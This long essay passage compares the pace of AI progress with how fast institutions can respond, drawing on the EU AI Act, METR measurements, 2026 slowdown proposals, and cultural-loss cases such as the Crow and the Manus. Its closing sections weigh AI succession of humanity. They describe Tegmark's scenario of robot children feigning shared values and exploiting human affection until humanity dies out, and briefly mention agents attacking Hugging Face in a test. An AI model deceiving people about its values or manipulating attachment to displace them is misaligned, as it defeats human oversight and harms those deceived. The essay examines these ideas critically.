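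Most of these steps have to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. If the whole response takes L months and some measure of the technology's capability doubles every D months, that measure doubles L/D times before anyone enforces the rule. Making institutions twice as fast therefore halves the number of doublings, as does making the technology improve half as fast.

Even gathering evidence can take too long. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, scientists had to publish an early update to the International AI Safety Report because AI was advancing too quickly for an annual review of the research.

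### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test because the EU started early and on its own initiative. The table lists the Act's main dates and how many times a technology that doubles every seven months, or every four, would have doubled between the Act's proposal and each date.

| Event | Date | Months since the proposal | Doublings at seven months | Doublings at four months |
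|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | 5 | 8 |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 | 7 | 13 |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | August 2026 | 64 | 9 | 16 |
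| New date for most high-risk duties | December 2027 | 80 | 11 | 20 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring and credit where mistakes can seriously harm people. The 16-month delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The work needed to apply the law therefore delayed it even after politicians had passed it.

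The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added them later, so the slow process did absorb one large surprise. Much of the Act concerns how people use AI. A rule that someone must be able to overrule an automated hiring decision still makes sense after computing power has doubled twenty times, but a rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them becomes outdated much faster.

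### Measuring the pace of AI

The doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a system to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and the AI is often much quicker. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. That is about six and a half doublings in under three years.

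METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The four-month rate therefore doesn't apply to the first two years after the AI Act was proposed in April 2021. With a doubling time of seven months until the end of 2022 and four months after that, there would be about 18 doublings between the proposal and December 2027, if the recent pace continues.

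These figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is about three to twelve hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. With its previous tasks and testing software, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days instead of 89. The tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI systems do worse on messier work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, also records a correction in March 2026 that affected its estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

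METR has since studied the pace differently, by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

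Outsiders can't easily check these results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the researchers also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A legislature that relied on public documents would therefore have started with an underestimate of how fast AI development was accelerating.

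### A century in a decade

The pacing problem could become much worse if AI speeds up research in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think something like a century of scientific and technological developments could happen in ten years once AI systems match human researchers. The supply of research would then grow with the number of computer chips and the quality of the software, and would no longer depend on how quickly people are born and trained.

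Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those six and a half years would shrink to about eight months. But voters and judges would think no faster than before. A law that took 80 months would arrive after as much technological change as once happened in about 67 years. It would be as if legislators had begun work on aviation rules when the Wright brothers first flew, and the rules had taken effect around the time of the Moon landing.

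AI could probably speed up institutions too, by drafting laws, analysing evidence and inspecting companies' records far faster than officials do. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for help from a superintelligence that shares human aims, but others arise before that help exists or must be solved before the opportunity passes. AI would also speed up some tasks more than others. It can read a million medical records in a day, but it can't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes five years to appear.

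### Slow spread as a source of time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have far more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the spread to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained much from electric motors only after owners had redesigned buildings and production around them, which took about forty years.

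American payroll records fit this view, since they show no widespread job losses so far. Something seems to limit AI's effect even inside Anthropic, where staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast. But these self-reports came from informal polls and may be too high, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

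Some harms don't depend on widespread use. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI had to adopt anything first. Slow spread gives institutions time to deal with AI in hospitals and banks, but much less time to deal with what a developer's most advanced system can do on its first day. The ways humanity might be replaced also differ in how much time they leave institutions. Uploading has to reach everyone, one person at a time, while a government could hand power to a single AI in an afternoon.

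Slow institutions can also be a problem in themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that regulators will fail to restrain AI in time and will also delay the medicines it helps discover. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. If regulators treated uploading like a drug, they would approve it in year seven or eight of the ten-year history from the opening. Everyone would then have two or three years to convert, and nobody would know how uploaded minds fare after a decade.

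### When governments move fast

Governments can sometimes act quickly. The US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Britain authorised a Covid vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, a little over two years after researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

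In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

In most of these cases, institutions could act fast because people had done some of the work earlier. Export controls already existed, so officials didn't have to wait for a new law. Regulators had emergency procedures for approving medicines, and researchers had worked for years on the vaccine technology. Governments had agreed on a framework treaty for the ozone layer two months before they learned of the hole. Acting this fast is much harder when the problem is new.

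The 2008 bank rescue came closest to starting from nothing. Congress gave the Treasury very broad powers, and within weeks officials dropped their plan to buy bad mortgages and bought shares in banks instead. Improvising this way worked tolerably well for money, which a government can borrow and later recover, but it would be a frightening way to decide who counts as a person after uploading.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

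On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They thought the world lacked even the institutions needed to slow AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting its pace. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted these mechanisms prepared but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

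AI companies would find it hard to slow down by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but slowing down alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further. He called for slower progress and argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He also wants more time for public deliberation, but says much less about it.

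A legislature can take more than two years to pass a law, which may be a long time for a research team. The final negotiations on the AI Act hadn't started two years after the European Commission proposed it. Amodei seems to recognise this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that "passing laws can take time", which is why he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

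A lasting slowdown in AI progress would help institutions with every new law, whereas a single pause can help them catch up only once. Suppose a law takes 80 months and AI capability doubles every four months, or 20 times in that period. A two-year pause at the start would reduce this to 14 doublings, but only for the first law. If capability instead doubled every eight months, there would be only 10 doublings for every law. Amodei's proposal is closer to a lasting slowdown, since he wants development to continue more slowly.

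Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither response addresses whether institutions can cope with the present pace. Trump's objection is that the United States could lose to rivals that didn't slow down, which could be true even if institutions are badly behind.

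On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a legal speed limit that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

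| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay adds only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, because research continues in the meantime. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also rest on the generous assumption that the waiting periods apply to every small improvement, with the longer one starting in January 2027. Even so, five months is a sixteenth of the time the EU needed. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, mainly because he doubts that anyone will soon know how to make superintelligent AI safe.

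Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently instead of pacing its development. A ban would spare institutions from having to keep up with superintelligence, but they would have to enforce it against developers everywhere.

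### Do institutions use the time they get?

More time helps only if somebody uses it. In the United States, for example, a bill to tighten the rules on adulterated and misleadingly labelled drugs reached the Senate in 1933, but Congress still hadn't passed it four years later. In the autumn of 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. Eight months later, in June 1938, Congress passed a law that also required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

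But the quiet years were of some use. By 1937, officials had draft laws and knew where the opposition was, so Congress could act quickly once the public demanded it. Time before a crisis seems to help mostly by allowing this kind of preparation. Amodei describes a similar pattern in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. For several years, he writes, few policymakers believed the danger from AI was real, so safety advocates pushed mainly for measures such as transparency laws, which would make a fast response possible later. Many policymakers became more willing to act only after Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cybersecurity.

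If institutions respond mainly to visible harm, their readiness depends less on how long a transition takes than on how many small, survivable failures happen before the large, irreversible step, and whether people have time to react to each. Twenty years with an accident every second year could leave institutions much better prepared than a century of smooth progress that ends in a single disaster. Small steps and the ability to stop would therefore matter more than a long transition. Preparation also depends on luck, because nobody can ensure that the first serious accident will be small.

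Some losses involve no accident, so nobody holds an inquiry into them. A language can die out because the last children who speak it grow up and use another one with their own families, and a craft can die out because the apprentices found better work. A legislature could have centuries to respond to such losses and never put them on its agenda.

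## What do people lose when their way of life ends, and does time help?

A people can lose a craft or even a language and still agree about what makes a good life. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asked what happens when their idea of a good life stops making sense too. His example was the Crow, a nomadic people of what is now Montana and Wyoming. They hunted buffalo and fought other tribes over hunting grounds until the US government confined them to a reservation in the 1880s.

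In 1927 Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white former trapper. He talked freely about his youth but would say almost nothing about the previous forty years. *Abysmal leadership theory* (Case and Gosling, 2011) quotes his explanation that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and "after this nothing happened".

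Yet during those years Plenty Coups took up farming, lobbied against a bill that would have taken more Crow land, and represented Native Americans at a 1921 ceremony for the dead of the First World War. Lear doubts that a depressed man would have done all this, so he looks for a sense in which the remark was literally true.

### Impossible, not just forbidden

Crow men won honour by "counting coups", which meant performing certain brave acts against an enemy and recounting them afterwards. These acts included taking a weapon from a living enemy, striking the first blow in a battle, and stealing a horse from the enemy's camp. *Chief Plenty Coups* (Krieg, 1966) records that the chief had touched an enemy in combat four times, stolen a tethered horse four times, seized a bow or gun five times and led eleven war parties. A warrior could also plant a stick in the ground and defend that spot to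 the death. Lear thinks these acts mattered so much because a people who followed the herds had no fixed borders, and had to make their rivals recognise where Crow territory began.

Lear argues that the reservation made such acts impossible, which is worse than forbidding them, because a brave man can still perform a forbidden act and take the punishment. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books (2007), repeats Lear's comparison with a restaurant. If the last buffalo is dead, a customer can still order a buffalo burger, though the waiter will have to refuse. If there are no restaurants any more, nothing she says can count as ordering. Likewise, once there was no war between the tribes, a man could still plant his stick in a field, but nothing he did could count as defending it or failing to defend it.

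The loss affected far more people than the warriors. Parents named girls as well as boys after a famous man's exploits, wives gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed largely for success in war. Lear uses the term "cultural devastation" for this kind of collapse of a whole way of life. Pretty Shield, a Crow woman who also talked to Linderman, said, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

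Taylor thinks people in modern societies find this hard to imagine because their lives have separate parts. If classical concerts ended, a violinist would suffer badly but could still be a good parent, earn money or work for her church. A Crow father who could no longer teach his son to be a warrior had much less to fall back on.

This gives modern people a reason to prefer a slow transition. A woman who loses her profession to machines at forty can devote more of herself to her choir, and if the choir comes to seem pointless when she is sixty, she may still have her garden. If she lost everything in the same year, she would be much closer to Pretty Shield's position. But people can move on only while they have something left to move on to, so a slow transition could protect the early generations and leave a later one with the full loss.

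### Thirty years of warning

In 1855 or 1856, when he was about nine, Plenty Coups went into the mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys normally did. He dreamed that the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground and that spotted animals came out in their place. Then a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, the home of the chickadee. The chickadee is weak in body but strong in mind, and learns by listening to how others succeed and fail. Yellow Bear, an elder, told the tribe he thought the dream meant that white people would cover the plains with their cattle and beat the tribes that fought them, but that the Crow might keep their lands if they listened as the chickadee does.

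According to Lear, the dream gave the Crow radical hope, which is hope for a future good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. Nobody could tell them what a good Crow life would be like without buffalo or war, but they could still trust that there would be one and act on that trust.

The warning came almost thirty years before the reservation, but the old way of life ended quickly. Krieg writes that Plenty Coups lived as a nomad for his first 35 years, and that the buffalo had nearly disappeared by the time the railroad arrived in 1882. In August 1883 Plenty Coups told a US Senate committee that the Crow wanted houses, farms and cattle, and that they also wanted to keep their government rations "because we don't know anything about farming yet". Only 20 of the 80 people working in the reservation's gardens that summer had done such work before. Two years later, a newspaper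 in nearby Billings reported that he owned fourteen log houses and grew huge potatoes.

So the Crow had about a generation to prepare, and they used that time mainly for politics. They sided with the US army against the Sioux and Cheyenne, and Plenty Coups later said this was the only way to keep their country. In the years after the alliance, he sent young people to university to learn what the white man knew. He also led delegations of tribal lawyers to Washington, and these helped the Crow keep large territories.

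But after thirty years of warning, they still did not know how to plough or what a warrior's grandson should admire. One reason, according to Lear, is that a culture teaches its young how to succeed and what to be ashamed of, but hardly ever that "this entire structure of evaluating the world might cease to make sense". There was also a practical obstacle. An elder who trained boys to grow potatoes instead of to fight in 1860 would have left the tribe defenceless against the Sioux. The tribe needed people who were fully committed to the old life for as long as it lasted, and sixty years of warning would not have changed that.

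The whole story also depends on what an old man remembered about seventy years later. He may have come to see his childhood dream as a clearer warning than it was at the time.

### Objections to Lear

Lear contrasts Plenty Coups with Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief who thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Around 1890, Sitting Bull supported the Ghost Dance, a ritual that was supposed to remove the whites and bring back the buffalo. Plenty Coups opposed it. Lear thinks the Sioux mistook a wish for reality. He says he doesn't want to decide which chief was right, but Taylor concludes from Lear's account that Plenty Coups understood the situation better.

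The theologian Stanley Hauerwas and his colleague David Toole, who reviewed Lear's book for The Christian Century, read Lear as siding against Sitting Bull, whose martyrdom they defend. The Crow ended up with more than many tribes that fought, but this is only weak evidence for their strategy of cooperation, because it did not protect everyone who tried it. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution and won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832, but the government still drove most of them from their land six years later.

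Hauerwas and Toole also object that Lear's insights are "parasitic upon genocide", because he uses the Crow to advise Americans on how to face the possible collapse of their own culture, which destroyed the Crow's. This objection also matters for the question of speed, because the Crow's despair may owe more to the conquest than to its pace. Their old life ended quickly, but it also ended because other people wanted their land, and the rations that replaced the buffalo kept them close to a government office. If the same conquest had taken three hundred years, more generations would have lived under it.

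Lear may also exaggerate how complete the loss was. Krieg reprints a newspaper story from January 1886 in which white thieves stole Plenty Coups's horses. He tracked them into Wyoming, waited until they were busy skinning a steer, and rode off with his own horses, theirs, their saddles and their tent. The reporter thought Plenty Coups was very proud of himself. It is hard to believe that this meant nothing to him, even if it wasn't counting coups in the old sense. Even his famous remark may only mean that he didn't want to talk about the rest, since he went on to tell Linderman that Linderman had seen it for himself.

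In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009) makes a different criticism, that Lear conflates two kinds of loss. A man whose wife has died can't have his old life back, but he still understands why he wanted it. A man who has fallen out of love can no longer see what he saw in her, and would be embarrassed to have her back. Dreyfus calls the first kind of loss cultural devastation and the second cultural collapse. He asks which of them Plenty Coups had suffered when he laid his coup stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier in 1921. Plenty Coups may have longed for the old wars, or he may no longer have understood why anyone would scalp a man over territory.

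Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that people easily overlook a breakdown in practical intelligibility because they treat it as a problem for theoretical reason. A man may be able to explain what counting coups was, and even miss it, without having any idea how to live by it now. This seems a fair reply, but Dreyfus's distinction is still useful for comparing fast and slow change. People who upload within ten years will remember having bodies, and some will miss them. After ten generations of implants, the last children may find a biological life as baffling as most people now find scalping. The slow change would cause less longing, because by the end nobody would understand what there was to long for. People who measure loss by suffering will think this better, but those who think the old life was worth understanding will consider it the more complete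 loss.

### Suicide and continuity in British Columbia

The Crow are a single case, but the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared nearly two hundred communities in their study of suicide among First Nations, or indigenous peoples, in the Canadian province of British Columbia. They started with a theory about individuals, that to care about the future, a person has to believe she will still be herself when it comes, however much she changes. *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations* describes interviews with teenagers in a psychiatric hospital about why they, or a character like Scrooge, remained the same person through great changes. Teenagers who were not suicidal could always give some reason, even if it was a childish one. Of those who were actively suicidal, 85 per cent could not, but that was all but two of a group of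 only about thirteen.

Chandler and Lalonde then asked whether whole communities need continuity in the same way. They counted youth suicides in each community, or band, from 1987 to 1992, and checked for six signs that it was preserving its past and controlling its future. The signs were self-government, claims to traditional land, a building for cultural activities, and control over schools, health care, and police and fire services.

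The overall rate of youth suicide was more than five times the national average, but more than half the bands had no youth suicides, and over 90 per cent of the deaths occurred in fewer than a tenth of them. There were no youth suicides in bands with all six signs, while in bands with none of them the rate was more than ten times the national average.

We should expect some of this variation because the numbers are small. Suppose that every band had 100 young people, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of suicide a year. About 55 per cent of the bands would then have no suicides in six years by luck alone, but the worst-hit tenth would have only about 40 per cent of the deaths, far short of 90. Bands also differ in size, which could explain part of the gap, but not why the rate falls as the number of signs rises. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* reports that a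 later study with more years of data also found this pattern.

It is much less clear that continuity prevents suicide. *The RISC research project*, a study of injuries in the same province, describes the finding as "not causal". A band in mourning may have little energy for a long lawsuit over land. A better-off band may also find it easier both to run its own school and to keep its young people safe. Chandler and Lalonde themselves treat the association as an early step towards showing a causal chain.

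It is also not obvious that the six signs measured culture. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* suggests that they also reflect local self-determination, and five of them look more like measures of political control than of tradition. Chandler and Lalonde later added data on the use of Aboriginal languages, which is closer to what most people mean by culture.

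If control is what protects people, the evidence does little to support slow change as such. The comparison doesn't cover how fast each band lost its old way of life, and a band can regain control of its school or fire service within a few years. The evidence does suggest that people cope better with a great change when they run their own affairs during and after it. They could do so in a fast transition, and could easily lose that control in a slow one.

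### The Manus, who wanted to change everything

The American anthropologist Margaret Mead thought that fast change could be easier to live with than slow change. In 1928 she lived among the Manus, a fishing people in the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. They built their houses on stilts over a lagoon, feared the ghosts of their dead relatives, and spent much of their lives paying off debts from marriage exchanges. During the Second World War, American forces built a large base nearby. When Mead returned in 1953, the people she had known as children had moved their village onto land, given up their old beliefs about ghosts and many of the old payments, and set up a school and an elected council. Paliau Maloat, a former policeman from a neighbouring island, led the movement behind these changes.

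In *New Lives for Old* (1956), Mead argued that the Manus had done well because they changed nearly everything at once, and because they chose to. The parts of a culture support one another, so if people change only some of them, the rest pull them back. For example, a young man who earns wages but still owes his wife's family years of traditional payments has to live by two sets of rules, and he may fail by both. If the whole village drops the payments, he has only the new rules to learn.

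The Manus case seems to show almost the opposite of the Crow case, although both changes were quick and nearly total. The Crow were conquered and hungry, whereas the Manus chose what they wanted from what they had seen of the Americans, most of whom then went home, and still had their fishing grounds. The contrast suggests that choice matters more than speed, though comparing two such different peoples can't prove it.

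Later research suggests that the break with the old way of life was less complete than Mead thought. In a 1962 study of the Paliau movement, Theodore Schwartz, who went with her in 1953, described an early religious upheaval in which people destroyed their belongings because they expected the dead to arrive with European goods. In *Like Fire* (2021), Schwartz and Michael French Smith followed the movement over several decades. On their account, Paliau promoted gradual reform while many of his followers hoped for a miracle, and he ended up as the prophet of a new religion. On Ponam, another island in the area, James and Achsah Carrier found ceremonial exchange flourishing decades after the war, paid for partly by relatives who had left to earn wages.

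These corrections weaken her example more than her argument about halfway states. In the ten-generation history, every generation after the first grows up in a halfway state, with schools, marriages and jobs designed for people with a different mixture of brain and implant. Some of them might enjoy that. But a defender of slow change has to count three centuries of poor fit as a harm, whereas in the ten-year history it lasts a decade.

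### What grief needs time for

The Manus in Mead's account don't seem to have grieved much for their old life. People usually do grieve when they lose something they love, and it can take years. They discover what they have lost only as they keep looking for it and finding it gone. They need to hold ceremonies and tell stories with others who remember, and to decide what to keep before they can commit themselves to anything new. A slow transition may seem kinder because it gives them time to do this.

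Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis (2018) described a similar kind of loss in a paper on ecological grief, the grief people feel when the natural world around them changes or disappears. They drew on their work with Inuit in Labrador, where the sea ice has become less reliable, and with farmers in the Australian wheatbelt. These people mourned places, knowledge that no longer worked, and the identity that went with it. A hunter whose father taught him to read the ice loses part of what made him a good hunter when the ice stops behaving as it did. People in both places also grieved for losses that had not happened yet.

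Psychologists call this last kind anticipatory grief, and have studied it mostly in people who look after a dying relative. A 2016 review by Mette Kjærgaard Nielsen and colleagues found little support for the idea that grieving before the death leaves people with less grief afterwards. Carers who grieved intensely beforehand tended to do worse after the death, perhaps because some people grieve harder throughout. Those who felt unprepared for the death also tended to do worse, so warning does seem to help people by letting them prepare and say goodbye.

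A warning of months may be enough for that, and a much longer one creates its own problems. When a decline lasts for generations, people never hold a funeral, because there is no day on which they can agree that their way of life has gone. A slow decline also still leaves someone to be last. The last fluent speaker of a language may spend twenty years with nobody to speak it to, and it doesn't help her that the language took two centuries to die.

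People can also grieve after a transition if they survive it. If uploading preserves people, those in the ten-year history could spend the next hundred years mourning their bodies, with whomever they liked. Successor institutions would have to leave them free to do so, but the change itself would not have to be slow. If humanity dies out instead, the last people have to do all their mourning in advance. A peaceful ending takes about 120 years, so they would already have a lifetime for it.

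### Hope without human heirs

When Plenty Coups gave up the old life, he could hope that later generations of Crow would find a new way of being Crow, even though he couldn't say what it would be. Lear thought they might need a new poet who could draw on the Crow past to create new ways to live. If other beings replace humanity, no human will be there to do this. People would have to place their hope in the good of those other beings, and if Scheffler is right about how much people depend on those who come after them, many would find that a poor substitute.

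Radical hope is a dangerous argument for handing the world to artificial minds, even though they might take up the human past brilliantly in the way Lear describes. It is by definition hope for something people can't yet understand, so an enthusiast could defend any successor by telling doubters that they lack the concepts to appreciate it. Taylor raises the same worry about Plenty Coups when he asks what distinguishes the dream from wishful thinking.

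The best answer is what Plenty Coups did in response. He made an alliance without trusting his allies, and he sent the young to learn what the government's lawyers knew. If either step had failed, the Crow would have seen it and could have tried something else. He also lived for almost fifty years after the buffalo disappeared, long enough to see that his people still had land. The last humans could check their hopes in this way only if their successors arrived well before humans were gone.

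## Can humans and AI successors come to care for one another by living side by side?

People who lived alongside their successors for long enough could do more than check their hopes against what happened. They might grow to love them. This is probably the warmest argument for a slow transition, and it has four steps:

1. People come to care about particular others mainly through a shared history of help, talk, quarrels and memories.
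2. Humans and their successors can share a history only while both exist, so there has to be an overlap.
3. A rich shared history takes years to build, so the overlap has to be long.
4. If the last humans love those who take over, the succession resembles leaving the world to one's children, which few people regard as a tragedy.

In the overlap argument, succession is more like adoption than descent, because the bond comes from years of living together. Like Moravec, Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) and a forum post called *A gentle apocalypse* treat AIs as humanity's children because they come from us. On either account, a machine that engineers finished last week could count as our child. The post does imagine a long period of human supervision, but as a reason to trust the machines to run the world, which is different from being fond of them.

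### Eigenism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has given the argument its most explicit form. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that a person's identity is a pattern of memories, values, relationships and projects, and that other people carry parts of it. A husband may remember years of his wife's life that nobody else knows about. What is in an agent's interest is then the sum

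S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) is that individual's connectedness to the agent's pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same number. Hendrycks wants something in between.

To measure connectedness, he breaks the pattern into separate pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it:

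c(i) = (1/H) × Σ H(X)/n(X).

The sum covers the pieces X that individual i carries. H(X) is the information in X, n(X) is the number of individuals who carry X, and H is the information in the whole pattern. A language with a billion speakers therefore adds almost nothing to the bond between any two of them, but a memory that only two people share adds a good deal to theirs.

Hendrycks estimates a typical person's connectedness to a spouse at 0.093, to an only child at 0.085, to a best friend at 0.020 and to a foreign stranger at 6.3 × 10⁻¹³. He puts connectedness to an AI companion with a deep shared history at 0.070 if it is sentient and zero otherwise. He describes the inputs to these estimates as informed guesses.

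Hendrycks uses the formula to argue against replacement. A utilitarian might exchange humanity for a larger number of contented digital minds, but a community that judges by its own pattern would not, because mass-produced AIs would share almost none of its history. However many there were, their combined credit could not exceed the value of their general knowledge. If they were less happy than the existing members, adding them would lower the score, because they would take part of the credit for knowledge that happier people already carry. Hendrycks concludes that new minds should enter society through particular roles and lasting relationships, and should have little autonomy until they are assimilated. He also concludes that they should enter no faster than society can assimilate them, but he doesn't say how fast that is.

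A small example shows how much depends on assimilation. Suppose a community's pattern consists of 100 equal pieces, its human members have a wellbeing of 5, and the successors have a wellbeing of 10. For each piece, the formula takes the average wellbeing of those who carry it, or zero if nobody does. The score is the average over all 100 pieces. The results below assume that equal numbers of humans and successors carry each piece they share.

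| Who exists | Successors carry 10 pieces | Successors carry 80 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 5 | 5 |
| Humans and successors | 5.25 | 7 |
| Successors only | 1 | 8 |

The successors are equally happy in both columns. If they replace humanity soon after they arrive, when they know little more than the language, the score falls from 5 to 1. If they do it after a long shared history, the score rises to 8. Under this formula, a slow replacement by friends can therefore score higher than both groups living on together, even though a fast replacement by strangers scores lower.

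Hendrycks plainly doesn't want that result. He says the community should protect living humans in their present form, because each is the fullest carrier of their own pattern. He could also reply that humans would go on adding new pieces, and that driving people out would destroy the trust everyone depends on. These are good replies to a violent replacement, but they are less convincing if humans just have fewer children, as people in most rich countries already do.

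The same difficulty affects his hope that AIs would protect us because losing us would mean losing part of themselves. An AI with a wellbeing of 10 might have a human partner with a wellbeing of 5 who carries a fifth of its pattern, all of which the AI also remembers. The AI's score is 9.5 while she lives and 10 after she dies, because it then gets full credit for their shared memories. It has a reason to protect her only if grief would lower its score by more than half a point, or if it might one day need her memory as a backup.

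Information is also a poor measure of affection. A blackmailer who has read ten years of a woman's private messages carries more of her pattern than a nephew who loves her. Connectedness in this sense needn't take long, since an AI could get much of the credit for it by reading everybody's diaries in an afternoon, without living with anyone. Uploads would score even higher because they would keep nearly all of the pattern. If they were also happier, the ten-year history from the opening would score very well.

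The weights themselves are hard to accept. On Hendrycks's estimates, the AI companion counts for about 14 times as much as all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined. He adds that everyone has reason to uphold norms against cruelty to strangers. But a person who followed these weights would still put her companion's pleasures ahead of most of humanity's, which seems an odd basis for defending humanity.

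### Tegmark's robot children

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined a succession in which love leads people to welcome the end of humanity. In his "Descendants" scenario, AIs offer every human an adorable robot child that learns from its parents, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the human population, though Tegmark thinks falling birth rates might do so without it. The last humans live so well that they consider themselves the most fortunate generation ever.

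Tegmark also raises the main objection, which is that the robot children might only be pretending to share their parents' values until the parents die happy. He thinks human affections are "easy to hack", so a superhuman AI with almost any goal could make people believe that it shared their values. No humans would be left to enforce any promise it made about the future. On a timescale of billions of years, this scenario differs from an AI conquest only in how the last humans live and what they believe will happen after they die.

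Developers can already adjust how strongly an AI seeks affection. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager for a relationship. The eager versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the distant ones, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions and brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing. People stayed attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less, so attachment to an AI can continue after its benefits fade.

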